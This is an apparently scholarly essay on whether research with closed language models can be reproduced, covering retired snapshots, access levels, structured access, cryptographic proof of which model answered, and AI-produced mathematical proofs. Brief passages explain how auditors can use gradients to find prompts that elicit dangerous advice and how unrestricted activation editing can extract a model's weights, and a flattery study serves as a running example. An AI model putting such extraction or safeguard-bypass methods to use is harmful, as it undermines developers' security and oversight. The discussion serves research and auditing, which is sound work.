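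A small change in a model's labels can make a statistically significant result insignificant. Suppose a political scientist uses the labels to estimate a trend and gets a figure 2.1 times its standard error, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the next month's labels lower the estimate by a tenth and the standard error stays the same, the ratio drops to 1.89 and the trend is no longer significant, even though most of the labels are the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that a few changed labels can be enough if they belong to observations that influence the estimate unusually strongly.

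Changes by the provider may not explain all of this variation. When Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated a task many times and averaged the output, the results still varied substantially. Results from an open-weight Llama model that they installed on their own hardware varied less than those from the other language models or from human coders. No provider could have updated Llama's weights between runs, so keeping control of the model probably helps, although Llama may just have been more consistent at these tasks.

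Barrie, Palmer and Spirling used the human coders to argue that crowdsourcing (paying many people online to label texts) is robust and that language models are fragile. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison measured variation across several models but within only one pool of workers. A fair test would compare several models with several pools, such as new research assistants each month, and nobody knows whether the human labels would still look as stable. This objection weakens the claim that people are more consistent than models, but it does not affect the finding that a single model's labels varied over time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of Barrie, Palmer and Spirling's diagnosis.

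Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found that its performance on some common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5 percent. But a score can stay steady even when many answers change, if about as many become wrong as become right.

### How often the missing model is to blame

Angermeir and colleagues examined what stops people from rerunning published studies of commercial models. They began with 85 articles that used language models, from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and the researchers could run only five of those. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce the other three.

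One of the two partial successes was stronger than the other. For a program that sorts computer logs, 25 of 32 published scores fell within the range of the reruns, and the others were close. For a study on detecting security flaws in code, about two-thirds of the results fell within range, but some of the ranges were very wide. In one configuration, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied between 50 and 82 percent over 30 runs, so any published figure between those values would have counted as a match.

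One of the three failures was the GPT-4 translation study described earlier. In another, on writing search patterns for text, 21 of 26 results fell outside the range. The third tested a way of adding information to prompts to improve models' summaries of code. In the reruns, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the standard approach with Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that they used a newer version of GPT-3.5 that needs different prompts. They could not repeat most of that study's experiments because those had used Codex.

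The other 13 studies never reached the stage of comparing results, usually because scripts were missing, instructions were incomplete, or the code depended on unspecified versions of other software. Missing weights were rarely the reason. Angermeir and colleagues list a retired model as an obstacle for five of the 18 studies, including two of the five they managed to run.

| Obstacles in the 13 studies that could not be run | Studies | Would the weights have been enough? |
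|---|---|---|
| Faulty or incomplete code, data or instructions only | 10 | No |
| Faulty code and a retired model | 2 | No |
| A retired model and a retired interface only | 1 | Possibly, with changes to the code |

Open weights would therefore have rescued at most one of the 13. They would have done even less for the larger group of 85 articles. Of these, 35 shared no code or data, another 15 shared too little to be usable, and eight did not say which model they had used.

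These figures understate the long-term problem, because Angermeir and colleagues made their attempts about a year after the articles appeared, when OpenAI still offered many of the models. Their reruns used one snapshot of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on 23 October 2026. They also deliberately did not ask the authors for help, which might have fixed some of the other faults. An author can still find and post a missing script, but only OpenAI can bring back a retired model.

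### How long closed models last

When OpenAI withdrew Codex, it kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but it now keeps them much longer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. The table measures each snapshot's age from the date in its name.

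| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 months | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 2 months | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 2 months | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

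If a researcher ran a study on GPT-5 when it was new and published it a year later, readers would have about four months to rerun it. That might satisfy the looser reading of premise 1, but not the demanding one.

The promised notice is not guaranteed either. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots three months ahead, half its minimum for generally available models. Its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but OpenAI did not state in its schedule whether one applied. In October 2026 a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

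Models can also disappear from one service before another. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before the date it later set for ending API access. Someone checking a study of ChatGPT as ordinary users see it would therefore have lost the model before someone checking a study that used the API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model that Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while.

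A provider can withdraw features that a study depends on even while the model is still running. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let new organisations fine-tune its models through its self-serve platform. They therefore cannot repeat a study that fine-tuned a GPT model there, even with the same base model and training examples. OpenAI also retires existing fine-tuned models together with their base models. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature. To repeat an older study at temperature 0, researchers have to use an earlier version of the API, and newer Claude models do not accept the setting even there.

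Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, compares these difficulties with those researchers already face with commercial software and outside APIs. The comparison is fair for APIs, but researchers can often keep running an installed copy of software after the vendor discontinues it, much as they can with downloaded weights.

### Saved outputs and longer notice

Authors can take some precautions without the developer's help, such as naming a dated snapshot, but this protects a study only until the provider retires that snapshot.

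Saved outputs can outlast the model that produced them. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, but Stanford (2024) still hosts the requests it sent to that version for a safety benchmark, along with the model's answers. Anyone can score those answers again or compare them with another model's. In October 2026, two years after the shutdown, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs from the same version and had received no reply a month later.

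The limits of saved outputs are clearest when a closed model acts as a judge, grading the answers of other models. Blankvoort considers such studies especially vulnerable because many of them use several closed models as judges. If a study averages the grades of three judges, readers can no longer repeat it exactly once any one of them is retired. They can still check the averages using the saved grades, but they can't have the original panel grade a new model and add it to the ranking.

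Longer notice would give authors time to run their studies again before the shutdown and publish how much the results varied. Journals could easily ask for this. The reruns would not help a sceptic whose doubts arise after the shutdown, unless the authors happened to have saved the outputs needed to check those doubts. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team, and a service meant for businesses may cost more than a university department can afford.

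### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer can also preserve a retired model without publishing it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It lists restrictions on research among the harms of retiring models, along with risks to safety, users and possibly the models themselves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the promise as going further than anything at other AI companies, but also wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models.

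Preserving a model does not by itself give researchers access to it. Anthropic describes storing the weights as low-cost and says the main expense is running models for the public, which costs more roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. This explains why a company retires models whose weights it could easily keep. It also supports releasing the weights, because the people who want to check a result would then pay to run the model. A developer could reply that occasional reruns for researchers would cost far less than a permanent public service, so it could offer them and still keep the weights private.

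Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company said it would keep the model available to paying users of its chat product, and to others through the API on request, and that it intended to grant these requests liberally. A researcher who used Opus 3 in 2024 may therefore still be able to have the work checked on the same model, if Anthropic agrees.

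Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for later models. By the end of November 2026, it had retired seven more from its API. On its retirement page, Anthropic says that requests to retired models fail and that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it gives no date.

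## Models as research instruments and as objects of study

How much a study loses when its model becomes unavailable depends on what the researcher used the model for. Suppose a political scientist uses a model to label 10,000 parliamentary speeches as hostile to the government or not. The model is a research instrument, because the question is about parliament. If a psychologist asks whether the same model flatters its users, the question is about that particular model, which is now the object of study.

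### One model in two roles

One way to tell which role a model has is to ask what a conflicting result from another model would mean. Suppose the political scientist's labels show hostile speeches rising from 20 to 30 percent over a decade, but labels from an equally accurate second model show no rise. The trend is then in doubt, because it was supposed to be a fact about the speeches.

A psychologist might have a model rate 500 poems twice, once with no information about the poet and once with the user claiming to be the poet. If the ratings average a point higher when the user claims authorship, the model flatters. A second model that rates both versions the same flatters less, but it doesn't refute the finding about the first model.

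Critics can therefore test the trend without the original model. Critics of the flattery finding need that model, so premise 2 holds fully for them.

### Simulated respondents and automated judges

Researchers use models as instruments and also study them as objects, and some uses combine the two roles. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* distinguish seven types of study, including those that use models to annotate text, judge quality or stand in for human subjects. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of political science, lists six applications, including the study of models themselves.

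In "silicon sampling", a model answers survey questions as if it were a particular person, such as a 45-year-old farmer. The model is an instrument if the paper makes a claim about farmers, which is most directly checked by surveying some, and the object of study if the paper claims that the model imitates farmers well. A paper can easily make both claims, and the one about farmers depends on the one about the model. If three other models give different answers, the claim about farmers is no longer supported, but the finding may still describe how one model behaves. If the researcher chose a closed model for convenience, that finding can be confirmed only by using the same closed model.

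Models that grade other models' work raise a similar difficulty. The *Guidelines* describe a study in which Lubos and colleagues had Llama 2 judge the quality of software requirements (statements of what a program must do). Its ratings agreed moderately with those of human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. Llama 2 was the object of that study, whereas a model that judges a chatbot ranking is only an instrument. Still, as with the panels of closed judges described earlier, nobody can extend the ranking without access to the judge. The organiser can avoid this problem by choosing an open-weight judge at the start.

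### Three problems with closed models

In March 2026 Michaelov and colleagues set out what researchers can and cannot learn from closed models. They focus on research that draws conclusions about models, and sort it by goal. Evaluation measures what a model does with particular inputs, such as a set of test questions. Comparison does this for two or more models. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Behavioural interpretability relies on a model's outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers inside the model as it runs.

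Closed models cause three problems for this research. One is the *versioning problem*, which Codex and the prime-number test illustrated. Past results are a guide to a model's behaviour only if its name still refers to the same system. Michaelov and colleagues add that some products adapt to each user's earlier conversations, so two people can get different behaviour from the same product on the same day. Authors can report the version and date, but this mostly tells readers when not to expect the same behaviour.

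The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders can't tell which part of a closed system produced a result. A system with a built-in calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model does alone, and a tester who sees only the answers may credit the model. The system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that most chat products add to every query, causes the same confusion. Small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so a difference between two products may come from their system prompts. In the flattery study, the provider might have told the model to be encouraging.

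Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, used Google's Gemini models to rate how emotional speakers were in videos, but Google's documentation gave little indication of whether Gemini processed the pictures and sound together or worked from a text summary. The difference matters because people who rated the intensity of Canadian parliamentary speeches from transcripts gave very different ratings from people who watched the videos (a correlation of only 0.12).

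The *information restriction problem* is that closed models generally return only text. A linguist can test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar most reliably by comparing the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. With a closed model, the linguist has to show it both sentences and ask which is correct. That tests the ability to answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Doctors who want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis have the same problem, because a model that writes "90 percent" may have given its answer a very different probability. Some providers report the probabilities of the text their models produce, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives researchers the probability of whichever token they choose.

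They draw these conclusions for each goal:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof (showing that some system can do a thing at all) | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Only in principle: the provider would have to solve the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparison | Only in principle: versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
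| Behavioural interpretability | Only in principle: all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | Sometimes: it may also take training data or code |

A provider could partly solve the credit assignment problem by offering the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting researchers control everything around the model. Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing the product as a whole. If the product stayed fixed, they could measure and compare its performance, but they still couldn't explain it.

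The "yes" for evaluating open-weight models is limited because, as described earlier, a model with secret training data may have seen the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer fully open models where possible.

They advise authors to use an open-weight model if possible, and otherwise to explain what the closed model puts at risk and what they did about it. They tell reviewers to treat failing to do so as valid grounds for rejecting a paper, which is much stricter than the conference rules described earlier.

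### Who can keep a finding checkable

When a model is only an instrument, the researcher can usually choose an open-weight one and keep a copy. A political scientist who uses a closed model instead makes the study harder to repeat. The developer had no part in that decision, so the sharing norm applies first to the researcher. The psychologist is studying the flattering model itself and cannot substitute another. If the developer retires that model, the psychologist has no way to keep it available for others to test. This makes the claim on the developer stronger, but it becomes a duty only with premise 4.

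Arthur Spirling argues for open models because researchers now depend on companies. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he objects that companies do not let outsiders inspect their models and may change the training data or their business plans at any time, which threatens research ethics and reproducibility. He wants academics to build open models together, as more than 1,000 volunteers did with the company Hugging Face when they made BLOOM, though he recognises that such projects have less money than commercial ones. Free commercial models such as Llama help in the meantime, but they leave science relying on companies' goodwill. Researchers who keep a copy of Llama can rerun the studies that used it, but they depend on Meta to release a successor.

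Anna Rogers's rule for authors and reviewers is that only an "open and reasonably reproducible" model can be a required baseline. In the 2023 post that Willison quoted, she defines a model as open if people can download it, run it offline and keep sharing it after the provider stops, and if the provider documents the training data for each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if its creators have published enough for others to rebuild it, even if that would take a supercomputer, as it would for BLOOM. An open-weight model with secret training data meets neither definition.

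Suppose a researcher reports that a new training method beats GPT-4. Rogers argues that without knowing how OpenAI built GPT-4, the researcher can't rule out that it already uses a similar method. The difference could also come from the models' sizes, their training data or a lucky random seed, and GPT-4 may have seen the test questions. Rogers would accept GPT-4's score as an upper bound, showing what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve, but not as a point of comparison.

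Rogers proposes that authors report an improvement over the best open model instead of claiming that "our method beats GPT-4." Although that claim is partly about GPT-4, the paper's real object of study is the new method, and the author can choose what to measure it against. ACL's item H14 gives authors some protection when they make that choice. The rule itself places no obligation on developers. Rogers says companies have every right to keep their models commercial, but that they give up the role of scientific researchers by doing so.

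### Whether an open model can do the work

There is now good evidence that researchers lose little by choosing an open model to label text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies. They labelled 100 texts per study themselves and gave the same texts and instructions to seven open-weight models and six closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

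On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average alpha was only 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that open models perform comparably to the best proprietary ones. The largest open model in the study has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single H100 processor.

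These scores measure agreement, not accuracy, and the human coders had no training or practice. On one task, identifying emotive rhetoric, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance, so no model could have shown any skill. On another task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the scores of most of the recent models. But Mistral 7B and one of the small Qwen models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated. An open model that works well with a simple codebook may not do so with a more demanding one.

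Licht's task was much harder, and closed models had no decisive advantage there either. On recordings of actors in a laboratory, Google's closed Gemini models and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen Omni models came close to human reliability. On real debates in the Canadian House of Commons, ratings from every model matched human ratings moderately at best.

Some tasks need abilities that only closed models have. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reports of a closed model's superior performance face the same three problems, so researchers should not choose one on that basis alone. That is fair for published benchmark scores, but the political scientist can label 300 speeches by hand and see which model best matches those labels, without needing to know why it does better. If the closed model gets 90 percent right and the best open one 75 percent, the closed model will mislabel about 1,000 of the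 10,000 speeches and the open one about 2,500. With 1,500 more errors, the open model's analysis is not obviously better science just because anyone can rerun it exactly.

In that situation, the researcher can still publish the labels for readers to correct. According to *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, economists who use programming interfaces in research mostly use them to acquire or encode data, and they can preserve the results.

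Cost is a weaker excuse for using a closed model than it used to be. Michaelov and colleagues point out that companies run open-weight models for customers at low prices, and that publicly funded services in the United States and Europe let researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open models for free.

### Whether weights are enough to study a product

When a closed model is the object of study, the researcher may not need its weights. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and Michaelov and colleagues say that research on how AI affects people should generally study the systems people actually use. They compare this to earlier research on gender bias in Google Translate. A psychologist who wants to know whether a popular chatbot flatters its users has to test the chatbot itself, including its system prompt, its filters and any stored information about the user. If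 someone later downloaded the weights alone and found no flattery, that would not refute the study, because the flattery could have come from the system prompt.

The weights would still help explain the finding. Researchers could run the bare model without a system prompt to see whether the flattery comes from the weights or from something the provider added. To repeat the original test, though, they would need a preserved copy of the whole product, or at least a full record of its added parts.

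Rogers agrees that independent study of commercial systems is "strictly necessary", but worries that a company may learn of a biased answer and patch only that answer before the paper appears, leaving the cause in place. A reader who tries the published examples will then find nothing wrong. Rogers suggests research that is harder to patch away, such as experiments on whether people trust a chatbot too much. Downloadable weights would be another remedy when the fault lies in the model itself, because a company can't patch copies it doesn't control.

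Some findings about a product remain valid after the product is gone. One real instance is enough to show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, which is why Michaelov and colleagues include existence proofs among the things closed models are good for. In their table, they assume that readers believe the instance is real. But a researcher could invent or misreport a conversation, and once the provider has changed the model, a sceptic could verify it only with the old version or the provider's logs.

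### Proofs from models nobody else can use

A mathematical proof requires no such trust, because readers can check it without the model that produced it. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of major results that were produced by models they had not released.

One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October.

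The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) describes calculating it by picking one number from each row without using any column twice, multiplying the picks together, and adding up the products for every possible way of picking. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method limited to addition and multiplication can do this efficiently for large tables. Anthropic published a proof on 23 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that it is 70 pages long, plus about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

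Anyone can check such a proof in a few steps.

1. Download the published files and run Lean on them. Lean tests every step of the argument and rejects the proof if a step does not follow.
2. Search the files for the word "sorry", which marks a step that the author assumed and did not prove.
3. Read the formal statement of the theorem and compare it with the one in the paper. Lean cannot do this.

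The last step requires expertise, but not the model. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) stresses that people have to check what a formal statement says, and notes that OpenAI's manuscript and Lean files are both public. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, and that Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one. Readers can make both comparisons themselves.

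Premise 2 is therefore false for these theorems. It is also hard to argue that the mathematicians should have used an open model, because discoveries like these may need the most capable models available. The computer scientist Yuen reports in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he tried GPT-5.5 on a problem left over from his 2016 paper and made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a proof.

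### Claims about how a model found a proof

Companies also make claims about how a discovery was made, and a correct proof does not confirm them. When OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, it said that the model was general-purpose and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem in particular. For claims like these, the model is the object of study.

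Claims of originality are another example. The newsletter writer mvidmar observed that Lean had verified every step of ten proofs in an OpenAI repository but could not check whether someone else had already written the arguments. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. To show this, Bloom needed to know the literature, and having the model's weights would not have helped.

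The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to resolve. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model the public cannot use, found that the equations can "blow up", and that Lean had confirmed the result. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. To answer them, an investigator would need dated records of what the model and the people directing it had seen. OpenAI sent Yuen a document about the model's reasoning along with the proof, and Yuen called it "interesting but opaque".

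Weights would help most with the claim that a model can find such a proof unaided. A copy saved before the proof appeared could not have learned it from the published paper, so rerunning it would test the claim. But a failed run would prove little. If the model finds the proof in only 2 percent of attempts, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 reruns will all fail. With 10,000 agents in each attempt, hardly anyone could afford 20 reruns, and the developer's logs would be more useful than the weights.

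## Whether researcher access can replace downloadable weights

A developer has several ways to let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights. If any of these gives a checker everything a downloaded copy would, premise 3 is false, and the developer can satisfy the reproducibility norm while keeping the weights private.

### Seven levels of access

The list below runs roughly from the least access to the most. The psychologist's study, in which a model rated 500 poems with and without a claim of authorship, illustrates what each level adds.

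1. Text output. The researcher sends prompts and reads the answers, which is enough to repeat the 1,000 ratings or try new poems.
2. Token probabilities. The researcher also sees how probable each possible next token was. A model that rates a poem 7 either way may still lean further towards 8 when the user claims to be the poet.
3. Control of sampling and the system prompt. The researcher can set the temperature and remove the provider's hidden instructions, and so find out whether those instructions cause the flattery.
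4. Fine-tuning. The researcher can train the model further, for instance to see whether a few hundred examples of blunt criticism remove the flattery.
5. Reading and editing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. The researcher can look for a pattern that appears when the user claims authorship, suppress it, and see whether the rating drops.
6. Use of the weights inside a secure facility. The researcher can run any experiment the facility's hardware allows, but can take out only approved results.
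7. Download. The researcher can run the same experiments anywhere, years later, without asking anyone.

A provider can offer a deeper level of access without a shallower one, for example by selling fine-tuning but hiding output probabilities. Repeating a study requires at least the level of access that the original study used. If a developer publishes a finding about the activations of its own closed model, customers who can only send prompts cannot repeat it.

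### What researchers use weights for

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 130 publications that used closed models, along with the 250 mentioned earlier that needed open weights. They sorted the uses of models in both groups into eight kinds.

Five kinds of research are possible only with the weights, including training a model further on general text, compressing it, combining it with another model, and measuring how it performs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals, mostly need the weights, because the few closed services that offer them allow very little. Prompting, which covers any study of inputs and outputs, is the only kind that does not need the weights. The research in the papers on closed models was almost entirely prompting.

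If nearly every paper on a closed model relies on prompting, as these counts suggest, then rerunning nearly all of those papers' experiments also requires only prompting. Limited access is then a smaller obstacle to checking the papers than uncertainty about which model they used and the short time models stay available. The counts do not show how often science needs weights, because CSET chose the 250 papers for needing them. They also do not show that researchers who use closed models are content with prompting, since those models permit little else.

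A critic may still need to examine a model more closely than the original researchers did. Narayanan and Kapoor explained the prime-number result using only prompts and published answers, but a critic who wanted to know why the model's guess had changed would have needed to examine the model's internals.

### The dispute over structured access

In 2022, Toby Shevlane argued for structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls how people use the model. The developer can then block dangerous uses and withdraw access if something goes wrong. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, warn that careless access can make safeguards easier to bypass, spread a model around the world with no means of recalling it, and leave overseers unable to see how people use it. They add that being too strict also has drawbacks,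 such as slower safety research and a more unequal say over advanced AI.

Some supporters of structured access have found companies' existing services inadequate. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager for the point that researchers need more transparent interfaces than companies offer.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send queries cannot audit a model rigorously. An auditor looking for a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice, and who sees only text output, has to guess, read the answer and guess again. Access to the model's gradients, which measure how a small change at one point in the calculation would affect the result, lets the auditor work out which changes to the prompt are most likely to succeed. A failed search by guesswork is therefore weaker evidence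 that no such prompt exists than a failed search using gradients.

These positions are compatible. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, which a developer could provide in a secure facility, and Shevlane's idea does not rule that out. Neither argument shows that the public must be able to download the weights. But both mostly concern safety and misuse, and a scheme that works well for auditors could still leave a sceptic unable to check a published paper five years later.

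### Experiments inside a model on someone else's computer

Researchers can already study the internals of a model they do not host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a programming library called NNsight and a shared service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for this purpose.

1. The researcher writes ordinary research code that names the points in the model's calculation to read or change.
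2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a compact description of those operations and where they attach to the model, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded across its processors. It runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one NDIF example, a few lines of code activate three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, which spreads the cost. The graph that encodes an experiment is a file researchers can publish, so a second team can send NDIF exactly the same experiment.

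NDIF works only with open-weight models today, because its operators need a model's weights to load it and developers of closed models do not share theirs. But the method does not require public weights. NNsight is open-source, and a developer could run a similar server for its own closed model.

However, deep access can reveal the weights. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and pass on the result, *y* = *Wx*. Suppose *x* has 4,096 entries. If a researcher who can edit activations sets the first entry to 1 and all the others to 0, *y* is the first column of *W*. Repeating this for every other entry reveals the whole table in 4,096 steps. Unrestricted reading and editing of activations is therefore close to a download, though it takes more work.

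A developer could guard against theft of the weights by limiting how many numbers leave the server. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If the psychologist's experiment returned one number for each of the 1,000 ratings, a thief would need more than 16,000 such experiments to copy that one table, and a large model has hundreds of tables. Many checks need little output, so a limit might do little harm to honest researchers. But in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list third-party access to models among the field's unsolved problems and warn that broad access may conflict with security.

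### Downloading a model and running it

Advocates of release also face a problem, because many researchers cannot run the models they are free to download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires thirteen processors. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20 percent more memory than its weights do, which raises the number to fifteen. They give an early-2025 price of $25,000 per processor, so fifteen would cost $375,000.

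Deeper work costs more. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory for fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, which would fill 41 H100s.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent, even though much better open-weight models had become available. They suggest that engineering and hardware constraints were part of the reason. The survey is two years old, and small models have improved a great deal since, but it shows that publishing weights does not by itself lead researchers to study them.

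Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. A thousand gigabytes of weights fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and the drive's owner can wait until hardware is cheaper, rent processors for a week, or ask any host to run the model. Most academics who use a very large open-weight model will also use hosted access, but unlike a closed provider's customers, they can switch hosts if one refuses a particular study.

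### What a substitute would have to provide

To satisfy the demanding reading of premise 1, access without a download would have to meet six conditions.

1. The checker can prove that the model is identical to the one in the original study. Otherwise a failed rerun may only reflect an update.
2. The model stays available for as long as people rely on the result.
3. The access is deep enough for the check.
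4. The developer does not decide alone who gets in. A company that can turn away its critics can choose its own examiners.
5. The checker can publish what the check finds, including the evidence, without the developer's approval.
6. A university department can afford it.

The first three conditions are partly technical, but the fourth and fifth are about power, and better software would do little to meet them. Someone who reads premise 1 more loosely could relax the second and fourth conditions and accept a few years of access granted by a cooperative developer.

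### Proving which model answered

Until recently, a closed provider could offer little beyond its word that it met the first condition. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that someone who queries a hosted model today cannot confirm that the advertised model produced the answer. For example, a routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text.

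Anthropic and its collaborators have built FlashProve, a prototype that uses cryptography to let researchers check which model generated an answer. The provider first computes a "commitment", a small file mathematically tied to one set of weights, and then sends a proof with each answer. The researcher runs a program that accepts the proof only if the committed model generated that answer. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it does not disclose the weights.

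Authors could publish the commitment with their paper. If the provider still ran the model years later, a sceptic could repeat the study and use the proofs to confirm that the weights had not changed. This would rule out an update as the reason for a failed rerun, without the provider having to show anyone the weights.

The extra computing is heavy for a commercial service but tolerable for a single study. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developers tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load, but the system handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100. If the political scientist's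 10,000 speeches came to 1,024 tokens per request, one processor could prove every label in about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes, and checking each one takes about 17 seconds on a large machine.

FlashProve has weaknesses that matter to a sceptic. Pogorelec reports that the developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean but do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A proof also cannot oblige a provider to keep a model running. After the shutdown, a commitment would only identify a model that nobody outside the company could use.

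### What developers' programmes offer in 2026

Most outside researchers use closed models as ordinary customers, and they now have less control over fine-tuning and temperature settings than they used to. Special arrangements for researchers have been limited. OpenAI's Codex programme was temporary, and Anthropic's offer of access on request covers only Claude Opus 3. DeepMind went further by sharing AlphaFold 3's weights with researchers, but that is a specialised scientific model.

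Companies give the deepest access to a few evaluators they choose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and said that Anthropic would do so at once. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Because this access is meant for safety oversight, a psychologist who doubts a published finding about Claude would have no obvious way to obtain it.

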